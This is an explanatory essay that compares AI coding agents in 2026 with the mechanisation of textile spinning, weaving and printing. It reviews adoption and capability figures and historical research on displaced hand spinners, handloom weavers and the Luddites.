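# AI and programming compared with the mechanisation of textiles and print

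## What is being compared, and by whom?

AI systems now write a large share of the world's new code. People who want to know how this will affect programmers, many of them software engineers writing on their own blogs, often look to two older trades. In textiles, machines took over spinning and then weaving between the 1760s and the 1830s. In printing, machines took over typesetting from the 1880s, and other machines replaced metal type in the decades after the Second World War. Both are cases of mechanisation, in which a machine takes over a hand task but a person still tends the machine.

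### The work before the machines

Spinning turns short fibres into yarn. A hand spinner began with a roving, a loose rope of combed cotton or wool with almost no strength. She fixed one end to a spindle, turned a wheel with one hand to spin it, and drew the fibres out thin with the other. The spin twisted the fibres, which locked them together. She then wound the yarn onto the spindle and started again. One spinner made one thread at a time, and one weaver could use up the yarn of several spinners. Spinning was therefore the bottleneck, the step that limited output however fast the others became.

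Weaving crosses two sets of threads. The weaver stretched the lengthwise threads, the warp, on a loom. He pressed a pedal to lift half of them and threw the shuttle, a small boat-shaped holder, through the gap, leaving one crosswise thread behind. He knocked that thread tight against the finished cloth with a swinging frame, then pressed the other pedal to open the opposite gap. He repeated these movements thousands of times a day while keeping the tension even and tying up broken warp threads.

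Printing a page took two kinds of work, composition and presswork. Composition was arranging the type into lines and pages. The compositor picked metal letters one by one from a shallow wooden case with a compartment for each letter, lined them up in a small tray in his hand, and slid spacers between the words until the line filled its width. He made the lines up into a page and locked the page in an iron frame. After the printing he returned every letter to its compartment. Presswork was printing the copies. At a hand press one man inked the type while his partner laid on the paper and pulled a bar, and a good pair managed perhaps 200 to 250 sheets an hour. Composition was a first-copy cost, which the printer paid once whether he made fifty copies or fifty thousand. Presswork was part of the per-copy cost, because every further sheet needed another pull of the bar.

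Software has a stage like the compositor's but almost nothing like the pressman's, since copying a finished program costs next to nothing. Writing the code is only one of several jobs. Programmers have to agree with customers or managers on what the program should do, which is often hard because the customer does not quite know. They design the program, deciding how to divide it into parts and where to keep the data. When someone writes a change, a colleague usually reads it before the team accepts it, a step called code review, and the team tests it. The team then deploys the new version to the machines where people will use it. Maintenance can go on for decades, as programmers repair faults, close security holes, and adapt the program when something around it changes. Alenezi (2026), in *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering*, a review of 48 studies, notes that through every earlier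 change of method humans wrote, understood and maintained the code while machines ran it, a division that AI tools are the first to disturb.

### The machines and their dates

Two kinds of AI tool belong in the comparison. Coding assistants suggest code while a person writes, and coding agents carry out programming tasks over many steps with little supervision.

| Machine | Invented | In wide use | Task it took over | Who had done it |
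|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning jenny | about 1764 | 1770s–1780s | Drawing out and twisting yarn | Women and children, mostly at home |
| Power loom | 1785 | 1820s–1830s | Opening the warp, throwing the shuttle, beating the thread tight | Handloom weavers |
| Linotype | 1886 (first newspaper use) | 1890s | Picking out letters, filling lines, putting type away | Hand compositors |
| Offset press | about 1904 | 1950s–1970s | Printing from raised metal type | Letterpress pressmen |
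| Phototypesetting | 1940s | 1960s–1970s | Casting and arranging lines of metal type | Linotype operators and other compositors |
| Coding assistants | 2021 | 2023–2024 | Typing out short or routine stretches of code | Programmers |
| Coding agents | 2024–2025 | 2026 | Writing, running and correcting whole changes to a program | Programmers |

The offset press and phototypesetting have separate rows because they replaced different workers, but printers often adopted them together. Phototypesetting makes an image of the page on film, and an offset press prints from a thin plate made from that kind of image, so neither needs metal type.

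Some of these dates are less definite than they look in a table. James Hargreaves built the jenny in about 1764 but patented it only in 1770, and Edmund Cartwright's power loom of 1785 worked badly until other engineers had spent years improving it. GitHub Copilot, the best-known AI coding assistant, reached its first users in 2021, but JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) dates its rise to prominence to 2023. In surveys that Alenezi cites, 76% of developers were using AI tools in 2024 and 84% in 2025. Two of the main agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, came out in February and April 2025. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers and reported that by the early summer of 2026, 90% were using agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily.

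The power loom took about forty years to go from patent to ordinary use in cotton. Coding agents took less than two.

### What coding agents can do at the end of 2026

A person gives an agent a goal in ordinary language. The agent reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the program and its tests, looks at the errors, tries again, and hands back a finished change for someone to approve. By December 2026 agents often complete jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

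The usual measure of AI models' programming ability comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times how long skilled people need for a set of software tasks, then finds the length of task at which a model succeeds about half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives that length as about four minutes for the company's best model in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. It has lately doubled roughly every four months. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Scores have also risen quickly on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair a real program from a real bug report. The best model at first solved about 2% of its 2,294 problems, and within two years models had nearly saturated the test.

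Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, used Codex records to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request. The share of individual users who had made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), more than five million people used Codex every week by June, and about a fifth of them were office workers other than programmers.

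Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training runs. An engineer gave Claude the problem with little more than some text and access to the machines. In about two hours, Claude tested settings one by one, isolated an obscure debugging option, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimated that a person would have needed two to three days. On its most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by a second Claude. In the same article, Anthropic says the remaining gap is in choosing goals, which includes deciding which problem deserves attention and when an approach is a dead end.

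The reported share of new code written by AI varies between companies. Google (2024) put its share at more than a quarter that October. Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026) put it at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the code. Meta was aiming for similar levels by the middle of the year, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a figure of roughly 80% that spring.

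These companies build the tools, and their engineers get the newest ones first, so their figures run ahead of the trade as a whole. The broadest picture comes from JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), which draws on the same survey as the adoption figures above. Developers reported that agents had written, on average, about 47% of the code they produced in the previous month. They had written 38% themselves with some AI help and 27% entirely by hand. (The shares add up to more than 100 because people picked ranges, and JetBrains averaged the midpoints.)

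Developers varied widely around the average. About 22% left more than 80% of their code to agents, while JetBrains classed 23% as manual coders, who still write most of their code by hand. About a third of developers in China, Japan and South Korea were in the heavy-use group, compared with about 16% in Europe. People who work mainly in C and C++, older languages common in operating systems and devices, wrote 38% of their code by hand. Senior developers were among the early adopters, and about a quarter of them let agents write over 80% of their code, a larger share than among juniors.

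Nobody has measured the share of code generated by AI across the whole industry, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out. Surveys also differ in what they count. A survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking software, put the share at 42% for 2025, but its question covered code that AI had "significantly assisted" as well as code it had generated.

### Three claims that rest on the comparison

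People cite the mechanisation of textiles and print to argue that programming skill will lose its value, that the world will need fewer programmers, and that software will become disposable. Any one of these claims could be true without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The claim about skill is that AI deskills programming, meaning that people with less training can do the work and employers can pay them less and replace them at lower cost. It would gain support if firms gave experienced programmers' work to beginners with agents, got equally good results, and paid less for experience. It would lose support if the pay premium for experience held or grew. A programmer forgetting how to write a sorting routine by hand supports the claim only if employers no longer need someone who knows how. A firm that stops hiring beginners is not an example either, because if it keeps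 its senior staff and gives the juniors' work to agents, experience has become more valuable to it.

The claim about numbers concerns displacement, the loss of work to a machine. Potential displacement is the loss that the machine's speed implies, and actual displacement is the loss that happened. Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* reports that agents and engineers together completed a complex move of old code to a new system six times faster than engineers alone could have done a year before. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, described a team on Google's Chrome browser that expected to do two years' work in three months. Both are evidence of potential displacement only. Suppose that programmers in general produced twice as much. If customers then wanted twice as much software, no jobs would go; if they wanted only half as much again, a quarter of the jobs would. The number of jobs lost therefore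 depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. It also depends on the rest of the work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that changes pile up at code review when agents are used, and where that happens, faster coding brings less extra finished software.

A fall in programmers' employment would be evidence of displacement if it began after the AI tools arrived, was steeper in the firms that use them most, and did not appear among similar workers whom the tools hardly affect. Steady or rising employment alongside much higher output per programmer would be evidence against displacement.

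The third claim is about the product. *The rise of industrial software* (Loy, 2025) uses the term "disposable software" for programs that nobody expects to maintain, own or understand for long. The reasoning, stated in *Disposable software* (Seth's Blog, 2026), is that new software is now often easier to write than old software is to maintain. If that is right, programs should have shorter lives, and firms should replace programs they would once have repaired. An increase in short-lived programs would not be enough to confirm this, because long-lived programs could be multiplying too. Programs that people made in an afternoon and still depend on five years later would be evidence against it, whatever their makers expected.

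Writers have drawn opposite lessons from the same machines. Conffab's *The rise of industrial software*, a commentary on Loy's essay, raises the possibility that programmers will follow the weavers from well-paid craft to near extinction in a decade or so, though handloom weavers took several decades to disappear. Loy also expects a great deal of cheap, poor software, but thinks invention will continue above it. *Disposable Software* compares cheap programs to fast fashion and predicts a market split between cheap and bespoke software, with nothing in between. Goedecke (2026), in *Software engineers don't get to be Luddites about AI*, rejects the comparison with weavers and likens programmers to the mechanics who built the looms. Much of the disagreement is about which historical worker the programmer most resembles. Another candidate is the compositor, a trade that software helped to end.

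## What happened to hand spinners after the spinning jenny?

Spinning employed many more people than weaving when the machines arrived. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that about 8% of the British population spun yarn for pay around 1770. That is some 700,000 people, nearly all women and children, and probably only farming employed more. By the 1830s factories had taken over the whole trade.

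### From the cottage to the mill

James Hargreaves, a weaver in the Lancashire village of Oswaldtwistle, built the jenny for his own household. He replaced the spinner's fingers, which could draw out only one thread at a time, with a wooden clasp. The operator trapped a row of rovings in the clasp and drew it away from a row of spindles, stretching all the rovings at once. With her other hand she turned a wheel that spun the spindles to twist the thread. Then she moved the clasp back while the spindles wound up the finished lengths.

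The first jenny had eight spindles, and the version Hargreaves patented had sixteen. The jenny was hand-powered, smaller than a loom, and better suited to a child than an adult. In the 1770s, parish overseers near Manchester bought two for poor families to use at home, at about 35 shillings each. At this stage the machine helped many of its users. In the pamphlet debate after the 1779 riots, both sides agreed that women using a jenny at home earned more than women using a wheel, though their estimates of the gain ranged from 20% to 400%.

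Spinning on jennies at home did not last. By the early 1780s employers had jennies of eighty spindles or more in workshops, often worked by men, and a machine that size would not fit in a weaver's house. The jenny's yarn was also too soft for warp, the lengthwise thread that bears the tension of the loom, so it served only as weft, the crosswise thread. Strong cotton warp came from the water frame, which Richard Arkwright patented in 1769. The frame drew the cotton between pairs of rollers, each pair turning faster than the one before, and twisted and wound the thread continuously, so a water wheel could drive it while a worker fed it and joined broken threads.

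Samuel Crompton's mule of 1779 combined Arkwright's rollers with a moving carriage like the jenny's, and made finer, more even yarn than either the jenny or Arkwright's machine. The mule was too large for home use, according to Lancaster Castle's *The Lancashire Riots*, and mill owners later ran mules by steam. In 1794 a visitor to a spinning mill, whose account Fordham University reproduces, guessed that one girl turning a wheel did the work of at least a hundred hand wheels.

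### The attacks of the 1770s

Hargreaves's neighbours feared that higher output would lower the pay per pound of yarn. According to Cottontown's *Social Unrest* (1998), a local history essay, they drove him out in 1768. The Peel family's works at Oswaldtwistle was attacked twice, the second time in 1779, when the American war had depressed the cotton trade. Lancashire Past's *Birkacre Mill Yarrow Valley Country Park near Coppull and Chorley* (2020) describes home spinners who could not sell their yarn and blamed the new mills, and crowds who attacked mills at Aspull, Bolton and Chorley.

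The rioters of 1779 broke both water-driven and hand-driven machines, but they spared jennies with 24 spindles or fewer. By then many of them earned their living on small jennies. They wanted to keep out the larger machines, which only people with capital could afford.

A booklet of 1780 proposed taxing the machines because they replaced workers. Schneider thinks this may be the first proposal for an automation tax. Parliament looked into the distress in Lancashire the same year. Humphries and Schneider report in a 2018 article for the British Academy that the government then did nothing.

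### Parish by parish

No official counted the unemployed in these years, so for the full study, published in the journal *Past & Present* in 2026, Schneider collected more than 200 written sources that mention what work women could get, and where. Three of them cover many places. Arthur Young, a writer on farming, noted local employment on three tours of England around 1770. Frederick Eden published a three-volume survey of the poor in 1797. The third source is the set of replies to a questionnaire from the commission that prepared the 1834 reform of poor relief.

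Young found work for women almost everywhere and spinning in more than half the places he described. Eden, who covered fewer places, found only a handful where work was scarce or seasonal. In the replies of 1834, by contrast, 34% of the 1,563 parishes had little or irregular work for women, 19% had seasonal work, and 14% had none. Some parishes belong to both of the first two groups, so between about half and two-thirds were short of work for women. A number of them mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked.

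These surveys did not cover the same places, so some of the change could come from the choice of parishes. Schneider therefore compared the places that appear both in Young's tours and in the replies of 1834. Around 1770 all of them had work for women, and in only one was it reported as little or irregular. More than 40% had spinning. In 1834 no spinning was reported in any of them, half had only little or irregular work, and more than 20% had seasonal work. This comparison is the strongest part of the study because it rules out differences between places as the explanation, though it does not rule out other changes in those places over the sixty years.

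The machines spread unevenly, which explains why Eden's findings in 1797 were milder than this. They took over cotton first, and wool and flax later. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, mentions jennies in two Devon towns in 1791 that had made the spinners uneasy but had not noticeably hurt their trade. At Pucklechurch, near Bristol, the machines were already pushing out the less skilled spinners. Buyers wanted finer thread from those who remained but paid by the pound, so the women did more work for the same money. In the eastern counties pay had fallen to 4d. a day, from 7d. or 8d. forty years before, partly because the wool trade was leaving the region. For many spinners, pay got worse some years before the work ran out.

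The mills could not employ so many people. Output per worker in spinning rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830, and demand for yarn grew enormously but did not keep pace. In the 1851 census, less than 1% of the population held the factory jobs that the new machines had created, and more than half of these workers were men and boys. Schneider concludes that about 7.5% of the population would have had to find other work. Comparing shares slightly overstates the loss of jobs, because the population had more than doubled. But even 1% of the 21 million people in Britain in 1851 is about 210,000, less than a third of the number of spinners in 1770.

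### Was it unemployment?

Schneider can count the places that were short of work but not the women who were out of work. Few women had a single occupation. A labourer's wife might weed and harvest in summer and spin in winter, so losing spinning took away part of her income, and a modern survey might not class her as unemployed. Some spinners certainly found other jobs. Farms that grew grain were also hiring fewer people at the time, which would have reduced women's work even without the jenny. The 1,563 parishes were only about a tenth of those in England and Wales. The men who filled in the forms often had to pay for poor relief, and they may have been inclined to dwell on the lack of work.

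Many economists, including the Nobel laureate Joel Mokyr according to Schneider, doubt that technology has ever caused lasting mass unemployment. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, state that the evidence is against large-scale technological unemployment in the Industrial Revolution. They note that working-class leaders complained of long factory hours, which would be surprising if work had run short. They add that machines could replace only some tasks and created demand for others, such as repairing the machines, supervising workers and keeping accounts. New products also created new trades, so a weaver's child could become an engineer or a telegraph operator. Mokyr and colleagues accept that the change was painful, but describe it as by and large "a one-generation affair". In a summary for LSE, they add that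 by many estimates wages took more than a working lifetime to catch up with productivity.

Much of this does not apply to the hand spinners. The cottage workers whom Mokyr and colleagues describe as wiped out are handloom weavers and frame knitters. Mill workers in Lancashire could have worked long hours while spinners in Suffolk villages had no work in winter. An earlier version of Schneider's study, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), dates the effects on women from the 1780s until at least the mid-1830s, which is closer to two generations than one. The parish replies are hard to reconcile with some scholars' argument that women left paid work by choice, because they preferred housework or leisure. The people who wrote the replies remembered that spinning had kept families out of poverty.

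Evidence about women's work in particular parishes cannot refute Mokyr's claim about the economy as a whole, because it cannot show that total employment fell. Schneider's big surveys also stop in 1834. The optimists seem to be right about the long run, but to have overlooked the largest group of people who lost out.

Schneider calls the hand spinners' case atypical because spinning employed so many people and the machines were so much faster. Victorian bootmaking went differently, according to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026). Machines destroyed 152,000 craft jobs, but 144,000 new ones appeared. Few working bootmakers lost their jobs, and the craft shrank because young men stopped entering it. Hand spinners had no such protection. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, nevertheless argue that machines may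 not have displaced workers on the scale of hand spinning at any time since. If so, the spinners' period is the best guide to a wave of automation as large as technologists now predict.

### Were spinners too expensive?

Historians also disagree about why anyone wanted a spinning machine. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that labour in Britain was expensive compared with capital and fuel, so labour-saving machines were profitable there when they would not have been elsewhere. He also argues that spinners' earnings rose strongly in the eighteenth century, and that this rise explains where and when the machines were invented.

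Employers paid hand spinners by the pound, so a spinner's daily earnings depended on how much she could spin. In Allen's account, a typical full-time spinner made about a pound of coarse yarn a day at 8d. a pound. Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, tested this against account books, poor-law records, diaries and the papers of spinning schools. They found that a pound a day was unusual, that spinners earned little even by the standards of women's work, and that their pay did not rise much before the jenny.

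Allen replied to Humphries and Schneider in *Spinning their wheels* (2018), before their article had reached print. He objected that they did not know how many hours their spinners had worked, so low earnings might only mean short days. He added that their output figures came mainly from schools and charities, which took in people because they were unproductive. In *Wages at the Wheel* (2019), Humphries and Schneider presented more than 1,500 further observations and argued that a master who paid by the pound did not care whether the pound took one day or two. If the cost of spinning prompted the invention, the relevant measure is the piece rate, and they found no trend in it that would explain the machines. They also cited evidence that clothiers in Suffolk set rates together at a yearly meeting, which would have helped keep pay down. They made the same case in print in *Losing the thread*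 (2020).

The point about piece rates seems to me the decisive one against a national explanation.

Hargreaves may have built the jenny because spinners were scarce in his district, around Oswaldtwistle, even though most spinners in Britain were poor. Cotton weavers there had to find their own spinners, and Yorkshire's worsted manufacturers were hiring the same women. Rates for spinning cotton in Lancashire appear to have risen in the century before 1770, perhaps by as much as half. Spinners' low pay did not protect them once the machine existed.

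### Where the new jobs went

Humphries and Schneider estimate that spinning mills in the 1790s paid about twice the long-run average for hand spinning. But hand spinners lived all over Britain, and the early mills stood beside fast rivers, often in remote valleys in the Peak District and south-west Lancashire. A farm labourer's wife in Essex could hardly move there, because the mills had few jobs for her husband. At first the owners struggled to recruit, and many took parish orphans as apprentices instead. When steam let them build in towns, the jobs became concentrated in a few northern districts, and men worked the spinning mules. Cheap yarn also created plenty of work for handloom weavers, but it was in the same districts and went mostly to men.

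In the villages that lost spinning, families came to depend on the man's wage before it was high enough to support them, and many turned to the parish for relief. Humphries and Schneider see this as one origin of the male-breadwinner family, which historians have more often explained as a choice. Schneider suggests that the loss of spinning was probably an important reason why women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s. This is hard to establish because so many other things affected women's work in those two centuries.

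Schneider gives several reasons why the standard story of the Industrial Revolution left the spinners out. Women did many kinds of work for different employers, and left fewer records than men with a recognised trade. Historians who believed that women had gone home willingly saw no unemployment to explain. Those who worked with statistics had no data series to use, and did not think of building one from written descriptions. Humphries and Schneider found that library searches turn up many works on the handloom weavers but few on the hand spinners, and most of those few are about spinning as a hobby.

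## What did the power loom do to weavers?

The spinning mills produced more yarn than the country's weavers could use, and for more than twenty years nobody had a machine that could weave it at a profit. Weavers became scarce and well paid. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, argues that their high pay eventually ended their prosperity, because it gave inventors a reason to develop machines to replace them.

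Britain had about 37,000 handloom cotton weavers in 1780, 95,000 in 1792 and 240,000 in 1820. Most worked at home for manufacturers who supplied the yarn, collected the cloth and paid by the piece. Before the boom a Manchester weaver earned about 70% of a building labourer's wage. Allen estimates that between 1793 and 1817 weavers earned on average 93% more than that ratio would have given them, or about a third more than the labourer. Economists call this kind of extra pay, which workers get because their skill is scarce, a rent.

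Plain cotton weaving was easy to learn and a handloom was cheap, so the premium drew people in. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, farmers could get enough workers only by raising wages. Some former spinners also took up weaving. For much of the country, however, the parish evidence on women's work contradicts the older view that weaving soon absorbed the labour displaced by spinning machines. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) follow that view in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*.

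### A loom slower than a weaver

Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, had the idea for a power loom in 1784 while on holiday in Derbyshire, where he dined with some gentlemen from Manchester. He told them that if a machine could play chess, one could surely weave. The chess machine, an automaton then on show in London, was a fraud. Cartwright's first loom needed two men to work it. He spent about £30,000 on improvements but never built a profitable loom.

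William Horrocks of Stockport did better. He started work on the problem in 1795, and in 1802 or 1803 he patented a loom that used a crank to drive its moving parts. It was still slower than a good hand weaver, averaging 35 passes of the shuttle a minute against the weaver's 65 or so. The weaver made about 100 passes a minute while weaving, but spent about a third of his time setting up and mending threads.

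Allen gives three reasons why a mill owner could nevertheless make money with the power loom. First, the owner could run it in a factory for 12 to 14 hours a day, while a weaver at home worked about nine and a half. Second, women tended it for less than a hand weaver earned. Third, in 1803 Thomas Johnson, also of Stockport, patented the dressing machine. Cotton warp needs a coating of flour paste to strengthen it, and hand weavers kept stopping to put it on. Johnson's machine coated the whole warp before it went onto the loom, so one weaver with an assistant could look after two looms. Two looms at 35 passes a minute made 70 together, slightly more than a good man at a handloom, and ran several hours longer each day.

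To find out how fast a power loom had to run to compete with hand weaving, Allen modelled the costs of a mill with 100 looms and a small steam engine, relying heavily on a doctoral thesis by John Lyons. He compared the mill's cost for a standard 29-yard piece of printing cloth with the price of the same piece made by hand, an average of 300 pence between 1800 and 1817. Without the dressing machine, Horrocks' loom would have produced the piece for 320 pence, at a loss. With it, a loom could match the handloom price at 33 passes a minute, just below the speed Horrocks had reached.

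Allen then repeated the calculation as if the boom had never happened and weavers still earned 70% of a labourer's wage. The handmade piece would have cost 245 pence, and a power loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to compete. Looms did not reach that speed until about 1820. Somebody would have had to fund nearly twenty more years of development without any sales, and Allen concludes that the power loom might never have been worth inventing.

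The close match between 33 and 35 depends on the method of calculation. The first version of the paper, Allen (2016), calculated the return on the owner's investment instead, and by that measure the loom had to reach 36 to 38 passes a minute, slightly more than Horrocks managed. Both versions support the conclusion that the loom was barely profitable, which fits its slow spread. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813.

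Allen's other evidence comes from Ulster. Power looms needed only small changes to weave linen, yet Ulster's linen makers still used handlooms in the 1840s, when cotton manufacturers in Britain had almost given them up. Irish weavers earned only about a shilling a day. After the Famine reduced the population, wages rose in the 1850s and linen makers began to use power looms. This is good evidence that wages mattered, though linen yarn stretches less than cotton, and technical difficulties seem to have delayed the looms' adoption even after wages rose. On the whole, Allen's argument is more convincing for weaving than for spinning, because there is much better evidence that weavers were well paid before mechanisation than that spinners were.

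### Pay fell before the jobs did

| Year | Share of cotton cloth woven by power | Handloom weavers | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 0% | 184,000 | Hundreds |
| 1812 | 1% | 208,000 | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 10% | 240,000 | 14,150 |
| 1832 | 55% | 227,000 | 100,000 |
| 1835 | 71% | 188,000 | 109,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 60,000 | 225,000 |
| 1850 | 97% | 43,000 | 250,000 |
| 1860 | 100% | 10,000 | 400,000 |

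By about 1820, power looms had caught up with the hand weaver's 65 passes a minute, according to estimates compiled by Allen. Improvements that Richard Roberts patented in 1822 raised the average to 76, and it reached 100 by 1836, 130 in 1842 and 200 by 1860. Later looms could also weave the finer cloth that hand weavers had fallen back on.

A handloom weaver's average weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830, according to the wage series that Acemoglu and Johnson use, which the statistician George Wood compiled in 1910. About 85% of the fall therefore came before 1820, when power looms wove only a tenth of the cloth. Cotton factory workers' pay hardly changed between 1806 and 1820, but it went from half of what handloom weavers earned to a quarter more. Allen dates the collapse of weavers' earnings later, to the 1820s.

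The figures probably disagree partly because they describe different weavers. Allen's calculations are for a good male weaver working full time on one standard cloth, while Wood's series averages over a crowded trade in which rates differed from town to town. Pay may have fallen early on because too many people entered a trade that was easy to learn, since the table shows the number of handloom weavers rising by 56,000 between 1806 and 1820 while their pay more than halved. After 1815, discharged soldiers were also looking for work. *The Industrial Revolution* says that machinery could not have been to blame for the weavers' distress around 1813.

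Acemoglu and Johnson put more of the blame for the fall in weavers' pay on the power loom, and so does a summary of their work, the MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026). A few thousand looms might have lowered the price of coarse cloth for everyone who made it, but neither work shows that they did. More likely, overcrowding and the post-war slump cut the weavers' pay, and the power loom then kept it from recovering.

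Nobody disputes that weavers suffered hardship. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds from 1818 to 1825, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Weavers had petitioned for the inquiry and had reason to exaggerate, but observers with no sympathy for them gave similar accounts.

The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles* saying that his opinion had changed considerably. Acemoglu and Johnson think the reason was probably the weavers' distress, which he heard about while serving on a committee on poor relief, although no document proves it. They conclude from the case that automation raises wages only if it also creates new tasks or more hiring in related trades, and if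 workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. Spinning machines had created much work in weaving. The power loom created some jobs for mechanics, but no other trade in Lancashire was growing fast enough to take in the weavers.

### Why weavers stayed

Handloom weavers' pay fell long before their jobs disappeared. In 1832, when power looms were weaving more than half the cloth, Britain still had 227,000 handloom weavers. According to the MIT Stone Center, they outnumbered all the workers in cotton factories until 1833. Most of the handloom jobs disappeared between 1835 and 1845.

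One explanation is that weavers valued their independence. A man at his own loom chose his hours, and many took Monday off as well as Sunday. *The Industrial Revolution* says that weavers clung to this freedom even when their earnings had become very low. But the freedom shrank as piece rates fell and weavers worked longer to make up for it. By the 1830s, people described days of 14 to 16 hours, six days a week.

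The lack of other jobs was at least as important. Weaving factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820, many of them women, and other factory work in the cotton districts did not expand quickly until later in the decade. An assistant commissioner who investigated the trade in 1840 thought the young men were either earning better wages or leaving. He most pitied the old, who had stayed on "in hope of better times". So the trade shrank largely because young people went elsewhere, as they later did in Victorian bootmaking. Unlike the bootmakers, though, the weavers who remained had already lost most of their income.

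### Who the Luddites were

At the height of the Luddite attacks, power looms wove about 1% of cotton cloth, and many Luddites had nothing to do with cotton weaving. This differs from the usual picture of weavers smashing the looms that had taken their jobs. The Luddites took their name from Ned Ludd, an imaginary leader whose name they signed on threatening letters. They came from three trades with different complaints.

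Framework knitters, who made stockings on hand-driven frames, carried out the first attacks in Nottinghamshire in March 1811. Schneider and Vipond recount that William Lee invented the frame in 1589, and that Elizabeth I supposedly refused him a patent because it would make beggars of her subjects. By 1811 the knitters made their living from the frame, and they objected to how some employers used it. These employers paid less than the customary rates, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, and used wide frames to make cloth that they cut up and sewed into cheap stockings, which soon fell apart. The knitters broke those employers' frames and often spared others nearby. In a declaration of January 1812, they claimed that a charter of Charles II gave them the right to destroy frames that made fraudulent goods.

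In the West Riding of Yorkshire the Luddites were croppers, highly paid men who finished woollen cloth by raising its surface and trimming it smooth with enormous hand shears. They did face replacement by two machines, the gig mill, which raised the surface with rotating cylinders, and the shearing frame, which did the cutting. The croppers had spent years asking Parliament to enforce a Tudor law banning gig mills, but Parliament repealed it in 1809. In April 1812 a large band attacked Rawfolds Mill near Cleckheaton, and the defenders fatally wounded two of the attackers. Later that month croppers murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall.

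Cotton weavers attacked power looms in Lancashire and Cheshire in the spring of 1812. At Middleton, guards fired on the crowd and killed several people, and at Westhoughton the crowd burned the mill down. Bread was expensive, and the war with France had closed many markets for cloth. The weavers had sought a legal minimum wage, but the House of Commons rejected the bill in 1808.

In March 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, although Lord Byron spoke against the bill in the House of Lords. About 12,000 soldiers went to the disturbed districts, and seventeen men were hanged in January 1813 after trials before a special court at York. The knitters also promoted a bill to regulate their trade, which passed the Commons in 1812 but failed in the Lords. *The Industrial Revolution* reports that 10,000 weavers struck in 1813, that strikers were imprisoned, and that the state then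 gave up trying to regulate wages. The knitters continued to break frames occasionally until 1816, when a raid on a Loughborough lace factory destroyed more than fifty machines.

Schneider and Vipond agree with the economic historian Alessandro Nuvolari that machine-breakers mostly wanted to steer employers away from machines that deskilled the work and required factory discipline, rather than to stop invention altogether. This describes the croppers and the weavers well, but the knitters less well, since their quarrel was about the pay and quality of work on a machine they already used.

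The largest attack on power looms came ten years after the Luddites, in April 1826, when crowds in east Lancashire broke about a thousand of them in four days. The Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'* describes a depression that began in 1825 and hit the cotton trade particularly hard, when weavers were already working long hours for very little. By 1826 the power loom had become a serious competitor.

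### The women at the power looms

The weavers in the mills were mostly women. The best evidence that they still had things to learn when a machine did the weaving, contrary to a common assumption, comes from the United States. Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, used the payroll records of a cotton mill in Lowell, Massachusetts, from 1833 to 1855, together with estimates of how long each task at a loom took.

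The power loom threw the shuttle and beat the cloth tight, but a weaver had to deal with its stoppages. At Lowell's speeds, the bobbin in the shuttle ran out about every seven minutes, and she had to stop the loom, put in a full one and start again. She also tied broken threads and had to notice faults before they spoiled the cloth. While she worked on one loom, another might stop and stand idle. A new weaver might keep her looms running only a fifth of the time. Beginners spent their first few weeks on a daily wage, because they made too little cloth to live on piece rates. Their output rose quickly at first and then more slowly, over six months or longer, and women with three or four looms took longer than women with two.

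The number of looms each weaver tended rose throughout the century:

| Year | Looms per weaver in the mills Bessen studied |
|---|---|
| 1819 | 1.8 |
| 1835 | 1.8 |
| 1855 | 3.4 |
| 1879 | 5 to 6 |
| 1901 | 7.3 |

Weavers went from tending two looms each to three in 1842, when trade was poor. Even experienced weavers could not keep up, and the mills had to slow the looms by about 15%. After about a year and a half the same looms were back at their old speed, and each made about as much cloth as before. The company kept them until 1867. Bessen estimates that the change lost the mill about 15% of a year's output per loom, and treats this loss as an investment in the weavers' skill.

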